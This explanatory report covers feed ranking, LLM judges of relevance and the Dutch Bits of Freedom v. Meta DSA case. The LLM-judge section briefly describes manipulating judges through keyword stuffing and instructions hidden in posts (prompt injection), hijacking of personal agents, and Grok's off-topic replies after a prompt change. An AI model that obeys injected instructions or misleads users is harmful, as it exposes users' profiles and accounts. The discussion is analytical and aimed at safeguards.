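- YouTube later lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and was above that of a comparison group without the change.
- Facebook removed some measures of quality, mainly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts. After two years it was less active than other users.

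Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. The results of a test that short would probably have counted against YouTube's change to tabloid-style videos and in favour of Facebook's removal of its quality measures.

These examples support patience more than user control. A quality score is the company's judgement and is the same for every viewer. YouTube showed fewer tabloid videos even to people who loved them and hadn't asked for the change.

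Survey answers are closer to stated preferences than engagement is. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used predicted survey answers in their rankings. Several platforms said that at least one of their prediction models was correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at 0.2, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. Such predictions can improve a ranking on average over millions of posts, but they are a poor guide to what one person thinks of one post.

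In a company post quoted by Social Media Today, Pinterest warned that ranking by engagement alone can favour clickbait or even harmful content, and cited its chief executive's comparison with a "car crash we can't look away from". Pinterest is unusually open about its surveys. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes how the company asks users what they find helpful, beautiful or inspiring, and trains its recommendations on the answers.

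But in a survey, the company picks the question, and answers change with the wording. Participants at the workshop noted that a platform can try different wordings until the answers to an innocuous question justify a demotion it already wanted to make. Users who type a request choose its subject themselves.

### Who should set the weight

A platform that sells advertising has a conflict of interest when it decides how much weight to give a user's requests. If the feeds in the earlier table carry one advert for every five items, the original feed shows 2 adverts per session and the feed with p at 0.9 shows 3.8. Adverts earn as much among unwanted posts as among wanted ones, so revenue nearly doubles even though the user's net value falls from 10 to 1. The company therefore loses money by giving more weight to requests that shorten the unwanted part of the session.

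Rewards for quick gains in usage push product teams towards this outcome even if nobody at the company wants it. Moehring and colleagues add that investors reward companies that deliver large audiences to advertisers. A subscription service has less of a conflict because a long visit brings in no more money than a short one, though it still has to persuade people to renew.

Advertising companies have a reason for restraint, since users who quit see no adverts, but in the model this protects users very little. If a platform can change only p, it maximises time spent by choosing the setting just before the user leaves, where the net value is zero. Competition should help, because a better alternative raises W and makes people leave sooner. But it helps less on a social network, where leaving also means losing touch with friends.

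Platforms have a good case for relying on behaviour. On several platforms, people with chronological feeds came back less often than people with ranked ones, and the difference lasted for months or years. Coming back is more deliberate than continuing to scroll, and in Kleinberg's model the reflective self decides to open the app. Stated preferences also have problems. Few people use controls, most survey answers cluster at the top of the scale, and people ignore things they say they want. Even in Milli's study, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall.

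Returning to an app shows that users value it, but they might value it more with a different ranking. Chronological feeds are also a weak comparison, because they ignore stated preferences too. Behaviour seems to be a worse guide to what people want on some subjects than on others, especially politics. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that posts get more engagement the closer they come to breaking Facebook's rules, even when people say afterwards that they don't like them. He called this pattern natural, but Moehring and colleagues disagree, because the ranking determines which posts do well and people learn from that what to post.

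Feeds sometimes give too little weight to users' explicit, repeated objections. Tech and Social Cohesion cites a 2023 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, about a Facebook user with health anxiety. The user asked for "less of this" more than 100 times but kept getting distressing medical posts.

Systems like CTRL-Rec and Shape Your Feed already blend behaviour with requests, so the open question is how much weight to give the requests. Only the company sees the experiments that would show how each weight affects engagement. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to keep a random group of users out of each design change for at least 12 months, publish the overall results and have an independent auditor check them. A platform could use the same method to test a slider that sets the weight on typed requests, and see whether people who were offered it still use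 the app a year later.

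## Language models as judges of relevance: errors, bias and manipulation

A platform that accepts typed requests needs a way to decide which posts fit them. Shape Your Feed and Bonsai use a large language model to do this, and researchers call a model used this way an "LLM judge". Suppose a user types "thoughtful politics, nothing cruel". The request doesn't define its terms, so the judge has to decide whether a post about water bills is politics, whether a long thread is thoughtful, and whether a cartoon mocking a minister is cruel. Cruelty is harder to judge when a journalist quotes an insult in order to condemn it.

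*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) includes a typical prompt for judging relevance. The model receives a user's stated preferences and an article, and must output only the probability that the user would be interested. If uncertain, it must make its "best guess", and the user never finds out which decisions were guesses.

Such guesses are hard to check in a feed because only users know what they meant. Search researchers have spent longer studying an easier version of the problem.

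### Grading documents at TREC

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has compared search systems every year since 1991. Teams submit ranked lists of documents for the same queries, and trained assessors grade the documents for relevance. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) reports that the grading usually takes six contractors two to four weeks, so researchers would like a language model to do it.

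In 2024 the organisers tried a language model judge alongside the human assessors. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) describes UMBRELA, a tool that uses GPT-4o to grade each passage from 0 to 3. A passage gets 0 if it is unrelated to the query, 1 if it is related but contains no answer, 2 if the answer is unclear or buried, and 3 if it is entirely about the query and answers it. The prompt tells the model to consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well the passage matches that, and how trustworthy the passage is.

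The researchers ranked the 77 submissions once by human grades and once by UMBRELA's, using 27 queries. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of systems:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical. When the researchers averaged each system's scores over all the queries, tau was 0.89, so the rankings disagreed on the order of about one pair of systems in 18. When they calculated tau for each query separately, it averaged only 0.55, so the rankings disagreed on more than one pair in five.

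Averages can agree even if the individual grades don't. In this invented example, two search systems return four documents each:

| System | Human grades | Model's grades | Human average | Model's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3, 2, 0, 1 | 2, 3, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 1, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The model gives all eight documents the wrong grade, yet it correctly finds that A is twice as good as B. That is enough for someone choosing between search engines. But a person reading a feed sees or misses each post individually, so it doesn't help them that the errors cancel out.

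UMBRELA's real errors didn't fully cancel out, because it was more lenient than the human assessors. They gave a 0 to about 52% of passages, while UMBRELA gave a 0 to about 32%. For a query about disposing of electronic devices, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a document on recycling batteries and light bulbs, which the assessor had marked 0. People make odd decisions too. For a query about high cancer rates on "the east coast", an assessor gave the top grade to a document about people of Eastern European heritage.

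A language model that judges matches too leniently lets weak posts into a feed when a user asks for "thoughtful politics". When the user asks for "nothing cruel", it labels too many posts as cruel and removes some the user would have liked.

The 2025 conference used longer requests and five grades. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, again found that automatic and human grades ranked whole systems similarly. On single documents, however, the best automatic grader gave the same grade as the assessor only 34% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both managed 29%. Some of that agreement is luck, which a measure called Cohen's kappa takes into account:

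kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The best grader's agreement with the assessors had a kappa of 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. GPT-5's kappa was 0.10. One set of automatic grades matched the assessors' grades 32% of the time but had a kappa of 0.

These figures probably understate how well the models would do in a feed, which often needs only a yes or no. *TRUE* (2025) found kappas of about 0.20 to 0.45 on other collections, and agreement improved when the researchers merged neighbouring grades. Human assessors also disagree with each other, but the 2024 study couldn't measure how much because it had no second set of human grades.

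But whether something is "thoughtful" is more subjective than whether a passage answers a question. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) tested a judge on systems that help readers assess whether news is trustworthy. The judge's ranking of 33 submissions had a tau of 0.68 with the human ranking, which means the two rankings put about one pair in six in opposite orders. Stronger models may close some of these gaps, but users will still need to explain what they mean by "cruel".

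### Should the model replace the assessor?

Upadhyay and colleagues concluded from the 2024 results that UMBRELA could replace human assessors for ranking whole systems. They also found no clear benefit from having people correct its grades.

Clarke and Dietz (2024) disagreed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They pointed out that including weak systems raises tau, because almost any judge can tell a bad system from a good one. Among the top 20 systems, tau fell to 0.51, so about one pair in four was reversed. Anyone trying to improve on the best search system depends on comparisons among these top systems.

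Their main objection was circularity. Clarke's team had built one submission to score well with the judge, by having GPT-4o grade passages and ranking them by those grades. This submission placed 5th under UMBRELA's grades and 28th under human grades.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did something similar, by re-sorting all the submissions according to UMBRELA's grades. The search results consistently improved according to human grades, but UMBRELA's grades became much less reliable for identifying the best systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on UMBRELA's grades but between 0.68 and 0.72 on human grades. Among the top five systems, tau was −0.40, which means UMBRELA's grades put seven of the ten pairs in the opposite order to human grades.

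Soboroff objects that a language model's grades cannot be used to show that a new system is better than the model itself. If the grades count as the truth, a system that interprets a query more accurately than the model will lose marks wherever the two disagree.

These are good reasons not to use a model to evaluate its own output, but they don't rule out using it to rank posts. The simulation suggests that an LLM judge could improve a feed. The danger is that a platform will use similar models to label the training data, rank the posts and check the results, as Meta largely did with Shape Your Feed. If all the models misapply "cruel" in the same way, the tests will count their errors as correct.

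Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found that LLM judges significantly favoured rankings produced by other LLMs. Their review also describes a more careful use of LLM judges at Microsoft's Bing, which has used LLM grades since late 2022. Bing chose its prompt by comparing the model's grades with feedback from real searchers, and it regularly checks the grades against those of trained assessors.

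### Machine-written text

If models prefer text written by other models, people who write their own posts will lose readers to people who use a chatbot. Whether models have this preference seems to depend on their training. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) tested embedding models, which a platform might use to fetch candidates before an LLM judges them. One model trained on human-written passages strongly favoured human text, scoring +96.4 on a scale where negative numbers mean a preference for machine-written text. After training on machine-written versions of the same passages, it scored −49.7.

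Models can also learn to prefer machine-written text without being trained on any. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that in ordinary training data, relevant passages differ from irrelevant ones in fluency and word choice, much as machine-written text differs from human text. A model can therefore learn to reward style instead of content. Both remedies the researchers tried reduced the bias.

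Balog and colleagues found no bias toward machine-written text in a preliminary test of LLM judges, so the bias isn't inevitable. But as people publish more machine-written text, a platform that keeps training on new posts will take in more of it, which could gradually create the bias.

### Political and cultural slant

In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google repeatedly pick ten posts out of 100 from X, Bluesky or Reddit, making 540,000 selections in all. When told only to rank the posts, the models picked ones that scored 0.21 higher than average on a polarisation scale from 0 to 1. When asked for informative posts, they still picked ones that scored 0.15 higher. On X, the models also over-represented left-leaning authors, although right-leaning authors outnumbered them by more than two to one in the sample.

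Other language models had inferred those authors' politics from their profiles and posts, possibly incorrectly. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using 10,000 posts from 1,000 people who had described themselves in a survey. When the models were given only the text, they selected some posts and not others, and the table compares the two groups.

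| Authors | Difference in share of posts (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Left-leaning | +3.8 |
| Centrist | −4.9 |
| Centre-right | −2.4 |
| Right-leaning | +2.6 |
| Aged 25–34 | −2.7 |
| Aged 65 and over | +3.5 |

Centrists lost the most. Much of the slant came from what people write about, since the models preferred long, negative and opinionated posts, especially about news and social issues. Those subjects made up 49% of posts by the oldest authors and 15% of posts by people aged 18 to 24. After the researchers adjusted for these differences in content, none of the models significantly favoured right-leaning authors, but all three still favoured left-leaning ones.

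All three models also picked fewer posts by Black authors, by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. Telling the models who had written each post changed little, so hiding authors' identities wouldn't remove the imbalance.

The advantage for male authors depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. It was almost zero with prompts for "popular" posts and 11.5 points with prompts for "controversial" ones. Neither study tested words like "respectful" or used requests from real users, and a personal request might override some of these tendencies. But the model would still have to interpret "respectful", since one reader may object to swearing while another minds polite contempt much more.

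A language model that judges posts by tone could also misread the way a whole community writes. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that hate-speech classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was written in African American English. Today's language models understand context far better than those classifiers did, but a platform should test for this bias before it lets a model remove posts for being cruel.

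### The same post, a different grade

An LLM judge can also grade the same post differently for reasons unrelated to its content. The review by Balog and colleagues describes research on "threshold priming", in which the relevance of the first documents in a batch affects how a model grades the later ones. In a feed, a model might rate a sarcastic post as more cruel when it follows ten gardening tips than when it follows ten insults. Shape Your Feed could have this problem, because its model scores all the candidates together.

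Irrelevant details can also change how a model ranks passages. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added invented dates to passages but left the text otherwise unchanged. All seven models moved passages with newer dates up the rankings. The average date in the top half of the results shifted four to 15 months later, depending on the model and the collection. When a model compared two passages directly, the date alone could reverse its choice.

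People often want recent news, but someone who asked for thoughtful essays may not care how old they are. A platform could hide the dates from the judge, or have it score the posts several times in different orders and average the results. Repeated scoring takes more computing power, and it wouldn't correct a bias that affects every order equally.

### Writing for the judge

Website owners have long stuffed pages with popular search terms, and this tactic can also work on LLM judges. Balog and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers added words from the query to irrelevant passages, and most of the models tested sometimes judged those passages relevant.

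Authors on a social network don't know what each reader has requested, but they can guess that many want posts that are calm, kind or thoughtful. Some would write better posts, while others would learn to sound thoughtful while saying the same things as before. A language model that judges posts by their style would reward both groups equally.

Authors can also hide instructions to the model in a post (prompt injection). This does limited harm if the model can only produce a score, but is more dangerous if the model can also open links, send messages or use the reader's accounts.

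Keeping the judge's instructions secret offers only partial protection. Clarke and Dietz point out that people can imitate a judge closely enough to exploit it without knowing its exact prompt or model. On a social network, people who post can also learn what works by watching which of their posts spread. Secrecy would mainly hinder users and researchers who want to know how the judge decides.

### Privacy and a shared taste

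A text profile is readable to anyone who gets access to it, unlike an embedding. Requests to exclude something can be especially revealing, since people often want to avoid subjects that hurt them. For example, a profile might record that the user avoids posts about miscarriage.

Language models can infer sensitive information even from public material. In the *Polarization by Default* study, two small open models read X users' profiles and sample posts and assigned the same political leaning to about 63% of the users, though they may have been wrong about some of them. A feed's profile of a person also draws on what they read and request, so it can cover subjects they would never post about. Keeping the profile on the user's own device would help only if the judge runs there too, because otherwise the device has to send the profile to a server.

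The other risk comes from using the same judge for everyone. Suppose 1,000 people ask for "nothing cruel", and the judge wrongly removes 2% of harmless posts. If its mistakes were independent from one feed to the next, each harmless post would be missing from about 20 of the 1,000 feeds. If the model classifies a post the same way every time, the post disappears from all 1,000 feeds or from none. The average number of mistakes is the same, but some authors lose their entire audience among these readers.

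Switching to another company's model might not help much. In 2025, Fröbe and colleagues found that language models agree with one another about relevance more than they agree with people. *Polarization by Default* found that models from all three companies it studied preferred polarised posts.

Models may also favour people who are already popular. In the study of 1,000 survey respondents, the posts that models picked came from accounts with an average of about 57,000 followers, compared with 6,300 for the posts they passed over, although the models couldn't see follower counts. When the models could see likes and reposts, the average for the posts they picked rose to about 116,000. A few very large accounts can have a big effect on such averages.

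### X and Grok

In September 2025 Elon Musk, who owns X, announced that its algorithm would be "purely AI by November". He added, in a post quoted by Social Media Today, that by December at the latest users could adjust their feeds "just by asking Grok", the chatbot made by his company xAI. TBPN Digest's *X overhauls recommendation algorithm* (2025) reports that in October he promised Grok would read every post and replace all the hand-written rules within four to six weeks. That meant processing more than 100 million posts a day. Pagan and colleagues report that by November Grok was ranking the Following feed as well as For You.

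AlternativeTo's *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license* reports that the system whose code X released in January 2026 uses a "Grok-based transformer" and almost no hand-written rules, and learns how to rank posts from users' engagement. Most language models are transformers, a kind of neural network, but a transformer can also predict what someone will click. X's August code ranks posts by such predictions, which is very different from reading a post to decide whether it fits "nothing cruel".

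The published code also doesn't necessarily reveal which posts the model favours. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, noted that earlier versions had openly shown preferences for Musk's posts and measurements that favoured Republican posts over Democratic ones. A trained model can have similar preferences without any code that mentions them. To find them, outsiders would have to test the model X actually uses rather than the small demonstration model it released.

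X can change how it ranks posts at any time. In July 2026 it began prioritizing posts from people who follow each other (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*). Many users probably welcomed this, but the company made the decision for them.

If an LLM judge ranked the feed, changing one sentence in its prompt could have an equally large effect. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised to publish the chatbot's prompts in future. Tubefilter's *What would happen if you could talk directly to the recommendation algorithm?* mentions allegations that both Grok and X's algorithm have been adjusted for Musk's purposes. People noticed the strange replies within hours because they could see them. Users would be much less likely to notice if a similar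 change made the feed drop certain posts.

### The case for a personal agent

*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024), first titled *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation*, proposes giving users a language model that works for them instead of the platform. It argues that this could address four problems with today's recommender systems: they depend on mass surveillance, concentrate power in a few companies, wrongly treat what people do as what they value, and leave users with little control over their attention.

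Most recommender systems learn what an item is about largely from who watched or liked it, so they need data on huge numbers of people, and the largest platforms have the most. A language model can read the item itself and compare it with what the user has asked for. The argument is that a small company could therefore offer a good recommender, and that people might eventually run one on their own devices.

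Such an agent could also combine friends' posts from Bluesky, Threads and Mastodon with new research papers and discussions from specialist forums. It would keep a profile that the user can correct and a record of what the user has recently seen. The record could help with requests like "half cooking, half football". Lazar calls these agents "Attention Guardians" in *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024).

The argument about surveillance is only partly convincing. Lazar and colleagues claim that users or regulators could ban the collection of behavioural data without making the rankings worse. Results from TEARS and CCBR suggest otherwise. Both lost accuracy when they relied on text profiles alone, and even those profiles came from users' past behaviour. Many people may accept slightly worse recommendations in return for privacy, but they would also have to trust the agent with a very detailed profile.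 Lazar and colleagues agree that users should have tight control over that profile.

A personal agent would do more to spread power, for the same reason that middleware would. But if most agents ran on the same few models, they would still share those models' biases. Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that companies could also use the agents to gain finer control over people's lives. A choice of agents would therefore help most if people could also choose the model and read and edit the agent's instructions.

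Lazar and colleagues admit that no current system is immune to prompt injection, but they don't think the danger is clearly worse than today's manipulation. That view seems reasonable for a program that only sorts posts, but less so for an agent that browses the web and acts on the user's behalf. Someone who hijacked the agent would get both a detailed description of the user and the means to exploit it.

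They are less worried about filter bubbles, because most people don't avoid other views even when they can, and users can ask an agent for variety. They have no easy solution to the effort of refining a feed, which made most Bonsai users stop doing it.

### Safeguards

Before applying a request such as "nothing cruel", a platform could show the user how the model interprets it, for example as "hide personal insults and jokes about victims, but keep political satire". The user could then correct the interpretation. This may also make the model's judgments more accurate, since *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) found that models judge better when the request is spelled out. Showing a few borderline posts, each marked "keep" or "hide", would make the rule clearer. Explanations of individual decisions are less reliable, because a model's stated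 reasons don't always match how it reached its answer.

**Samples of removed posts.** A platform could let users review a random sample of the posts the judge removed, to help them find mistakes. If one in ten removals is wrong, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one mistake (1 − 0.9²⁰). Reviewing should be optional, and the platform could show short descriptions instead of the posts, since people who asked to avoid cruelty may not want to read it.

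**Caution when the model is unsure.** *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes the goal of having models judge the cases they are confident about and people judge the rest. A feed could apply this by moving a post down instead of removing it when the model is unsure, or by occasionally asking the user. The confidence threshold would need testing, because models can be wrong even when they are confident.

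**Appeals.** A "this should have been in my feed" button could restore a post and offer to change the rule that removed it. Authors have a weaker claim than users, because nobody has a right to appear in a stranger's feed. But if a model misclassifies posts in a dialect as cruel across a million feeds, the people who write in it have a legitimate complaint, though they would need figures from the platform to discover the problem.

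**Outside audits.** Auditors can look for such patterns as Pagan and his co-authors did in their studies, by giving the judge a fixed set of posts, changing one thing at a time, and comparing which authors gain or lose. To test a real feed, auditors would need access to the platform's own model and prompts, and a record of when either changed. They would need to repeat the tests after each major change.

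Auditors would still need people to label posts, because another model's labels may contain the same mistakes. *The RAT* (2026) found that LLM judges accepted too many wrong answers and so overestimated how well systems performed. Adding 5,000 automatic judgments to 200 human ones narrowed the range of uncertainty only from 0.094 to 0.080. When a request is personal, at least some of the labels should come from the user who typed it, since an outside assessor would also be guessing what that user meant by "cruel".

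## Bits of Freedom v. Meta: the right to a feed without profiling

Companies and volunteers chose to offer most of the controls described so far, and they can withdraw them. But the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. In an early test of what this right means in practice, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in Amsterdam over Facebook and Instagram.

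### Articles 27, 38 and 25

Article 27, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions, along with any options for changing them. Platforms must include the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. For example, X would have to explain that replies count for more than likes, but not necessarily that a reply's weight is 5.

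If a platform offers more than one way of ordering a feed, Article 27(3) requires it to let users select and change their preferred option at any time. The control must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the app where the ranked items appear.

Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option not based on profiling for each of their recommender systems. Article 27 has no such requirement. A platform with a non-profiled home feed must therefore also offer a non-profiled option for its video section. Article 38 doesn't require chronological order, so a list of popular posts that is the same for everyone would also qualify.

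Article 25 prohibits interfaces, often called "dark patterns", that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), by EDRi, a Brussels-based network of digital rights groups, quotes the law's preamble, which covers designs that distort choices "either on purpose or in effect". A complainant therefore shouldn't need to prove that a company meant to mislead users.

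### How Dutch users reached the chronological feed

Meta had offered a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram since March 2022. Bits of Freedom's *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), an extract from its summons, describes how hard it was to find. On Instagram for Android, the option was behind the Instagram logo, and nothing indicated that the logo was a menu. On iPhones, users had to tap a small "v" next to "For you". Facebook users had to go to a separate menu, where the option had the uninformative name "Feeds".

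Both apps also returned to the profiled feed whenever the user closed and reopened them. Users had to go back to the profiled feed to read their direct messages or see their notifications. They could sort comments chronologically, but had to do so again for each post.

In April 2025 Bits of Freedom and other groups complained to the Irish regulator, which supervises Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. Then the Dutch government fell, and the country scheduled an election for 29 October. Rejo Zenger of Bits of Freedom explains in Jahangir (2025), *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement*, that the group couldn't wait for the regulators. A Dutch court could rule within weeks, but only for the Netherlands, where about 9.9 million people used Facebook and 8.2 million used Instagram.

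### The ruling of 2 October 2025

A judge of the Amsterdam District Court heard the case in summary proceedings, a fast procedure that leads to provisional orders, and found that Meta had broken the law. Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* quotes the reasoning at length. The judge reasoned that users choose the non-profiled feed deliberately, and that moving to another part of the app doesn't show they have changed their minds, so resetting the feed undoes a choice they still stand by.

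Having to choose "again and again" leads to what the judge called choice fatigue. People end up with the profiled feed because they are tired of rejecting it. The judge considered this an infringement of their autonomy under Article 25. The resets also broke Article 27(3), because the right to select an option has little value if the selection isn't kept.

According to *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper, the judge found it plausible that the resets caused choice fatigue. The accounts of the ruling don't mention measurements of how many users gave up. But the judge's assumption fits what platforms have found about the power of defaults, as in Meta's test of hidden like counts.

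The judge gave Meta two weeks to do two things in the Netherlands:

- **Keep the user's choice.** It must survive a visit to another section and the closing and reopening of the app or website.
- **Make the option easy to reach.** This applied to Instagram's home page on Android, Facebook's home page, and Reels on both services.

The judge pointed to the comments section, where users could directly press "For you" or "Latest", as a model. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it failed to comply fully, up to €5 million.

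Neither order dealt with Bits of Freedom's complaint in the summons that Meta described its ranking signals vaguely and failed to explain their relative importance, as Article 27 requires. The judge also didn't decide whether Meta could leave functions such as direct messages out of the chronological feed, because the group hadn't attached a specific claim to its complaint about this.

### Three months instead of two weeks

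Meta had argued that any order should lapse after the election, and also that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Each is a normal argument for a defendant to make, but Fabbri points out that accepting both would have meant no change at all.

Meta then appealed and asked the court to suspend the orders until 31 January 2026. It argued that the changes affected the core of its systems, and that it had to test them and get them through Apple's and Google's app reviews. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) ruled on 28 October, the day before the election. It accepted that a quick temporary fix would save little time and carry much greater risks. It suspended the orders until 31 December, so Dutch voters went to the polls without the control that Bits of Freedom had sued to get them before the election.

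Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling and far sooner than its original estimate. But about 4% of users wouldn't see them until mid-March, because Meta was still fixing bugs. If that share was the same on both apps, nearly 400,000 people on Facebook and more than 300,000 on Instagram had to wait, though many people were probably in both groups.

Penalties could run from 1 January, so the delay until 6 January alone might cost Meta €500,000 to €600,000. The orders required full compliance, so Bits of Freedom could argue that penalties kept accumulating while some users still had the old design. On that argument, the penalties would have passed €7 million by mid-March, more than the original cap. In late August, Zenger wrote in Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) that the two sides were still discussing whether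 Meta had carried out the orders on time.

Zenger also said that compliance was hard to check because Meta often shows different versions of an interface to different groups to see which works best. When testers saw an unexpected screen, they couldn't tell whether it was an experiment, a bug or a failure to comply. They eventually concluded that Meta now appeared to be following all the orders.

### What the appeal decided

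The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) ruled on 10 March. Meta had withdrawn the four grounds of appeal that dealt with the substance of the case one working day before the hearing, according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026). Meta told the court that it still disagreed with the finding against it and would fight it in full proceedings.

The appeal judges therefore never decided whether Facebook and Instagram had broken the DSA. The finding that they had still rests on the provisional ruling of October 2025. Some accounts make the appeal sound more decisive, such as EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026), which says the court confirmed Meta's "continuing unlawful conduct". In the full English translation, that phrase is part of a sentence describing what Bits of Freedom's claims were meant to stop, and the sentence includes the word "alleged".

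The court mainly ruled on urgency and penalties. It held that a claim to stop an ongoing breach of the DSA and protect people's freedom to gather information is urgent by nature, even after an election. It also raised the cap on penalties from €5 million to €10 million, though Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. It did so partly because Meta could reach the old cap quickly. At €100,000 a day, that would have taken 50 days, after which further delay would have cost Meta nothing. The new cap would take 100 days to reach.

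The court rejected Bits of Freedom's objection to the "v" symbol, which Instagram used on iPhones and in the comments section. It found the symbol accessible enough because people commonly understand it as an arrow that opens a drop-down menu. The loss matters less now that the app has to remember the user's choice, since a user only needs to find the arrow once.

The court again didn't rule on functions missing from the non-profiled feed, because Bits of Freedom hadn't properly appealed that point or added a claim about it. Users who open their messages should now find their chosen feed when they return. But another court would have to decide whether Meta may make the non-profiled feed less useful in other ways.

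Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, where the case was still pending in late August. That court checks whether the lower courts applied the law correctly and doesn't reconsider the facts. Fabbri thinks the Supreme Court's ruling could set a precedent for Articles 27 and 38 across the EU. That seems optimistic, because Meta dropped its arguments about those articles before the appeal judges could address them. The full proceedings Meta has announced are more likely to test what the articles require.

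### National courts or the Commission

Meta's main public objection is that a national court heard the case. In a statement quoted in AFP's *Meta must ease access to non-profiled timeline* (2025), it called the European Commission "our DSA regulator in Europe" and argued that lawsuits in individual countries threaten the single market. Meta also said it had made substantial changes to comply with the DSA and had told Dutch users how to turn off personalisation. After the appeal, Sterling's *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* quoted a spokesperson as "confident in our compliance with the DSA".

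Meta is right that national rulings can make the law differ between EU countries. Courts in the 27 countries could each approve a different menu, and when Meta changed Instagram for Dutch users, Belgian users did not get the new version. However, Meta created that difference by changing its apps only in the Netherlands. The ruling did not stop it from making the same changes across the EU.

The Dutch government also rejected the idea that only regulators should enforce the DSA. In *Vragen van het lid Kathmann* (Kathmann, Karremans and Van Marum, 2025), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, ministers noted that the DSA expressly leaves room for civil lawsuits, including collective ones, and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means.

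Zenger goes further and says there is no hierarchy between national courts, regulators and the Commission. That is a little too strong, because the DSA forbids national courts from contradicting an existing Commission decision. But according to Fabbri, the Commission hadn't issued an official interpretation of Article 27(3), so the Amsterdam judge had nothing to contradict. Leaving the matter to the Commission would have meant waiting indefinitely.

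The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, has since opened two investigations into Meta. It announced on 5 May, in *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026), that it would examine whether users can easily select and change their feed, and whether the apps manipulate them into staying with the one based on profiling. The investigations concern Articles 27(3) and 25(1). They don't cover Article 38, which no regulator except the Commission can enforce.

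The announcement came 13 months after the complaint by Bits of Freedom and its partners, whereas the Amsterdam court ruled less than four weeks after the summons. But an Irish decision could change the apps throughout the EU, and the regulator can impose fines of up to 6% of turnover, which could run to billions of euros for Meta. Neither investigation appears to have led to a decision yet.

### YouTube's empty home page

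In March 2026, EDRi filed a complaint with the Belgian regulator about YouTube, which has no switch labelled as a non-profiled feed. To get one, users have to turn off their watch history, which also means giving up a convenient list of the videos they have seen. EDRi counted at least five steps on the website and seven in the Android app, none of which mentions that a non-profiled option exists, while turning profiling back on takes two clicks.

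When the history is off, the home page shows no recommendations, only a prompt to turn the history back on. Recommendations still appear beside a video while it plays, and EDRi presumes that these don't involve profiling.

Article 38 requires an alternative for each recommender system, and an empty page doesn't recommend anything, though Google could argue that it complies because it involves no profiling. EDRi suggests filling the page with a curated list, or with the videos most watched in the past hour, day or week. It also wants YouTube to separate the choice of feed from the watch history and remember that choice across devices. The Dutch ruling supports EDRi on visibility and on treating each section separately, but it doesn't bind the Belgian regulator. There is no sign of a decision on this complaint so far.

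EDRi also objects to the permanent prompt on the home page. The prompt differs from Meta's resets because YouTube leaves the history off but keeps asking the user to reconsider. Article 25 names repeated requests for a choice the user has already made as a practice on which the Commission may issue guidelines.

### How many people use the option

Nobody outside the companies seems to know how many people choose a non-profiled feed. Even the Commission lacks good data. Fabbri reports that in August 2025 the Commission sought outside experts to help it understand, among other things, how often users switch to such a feed.

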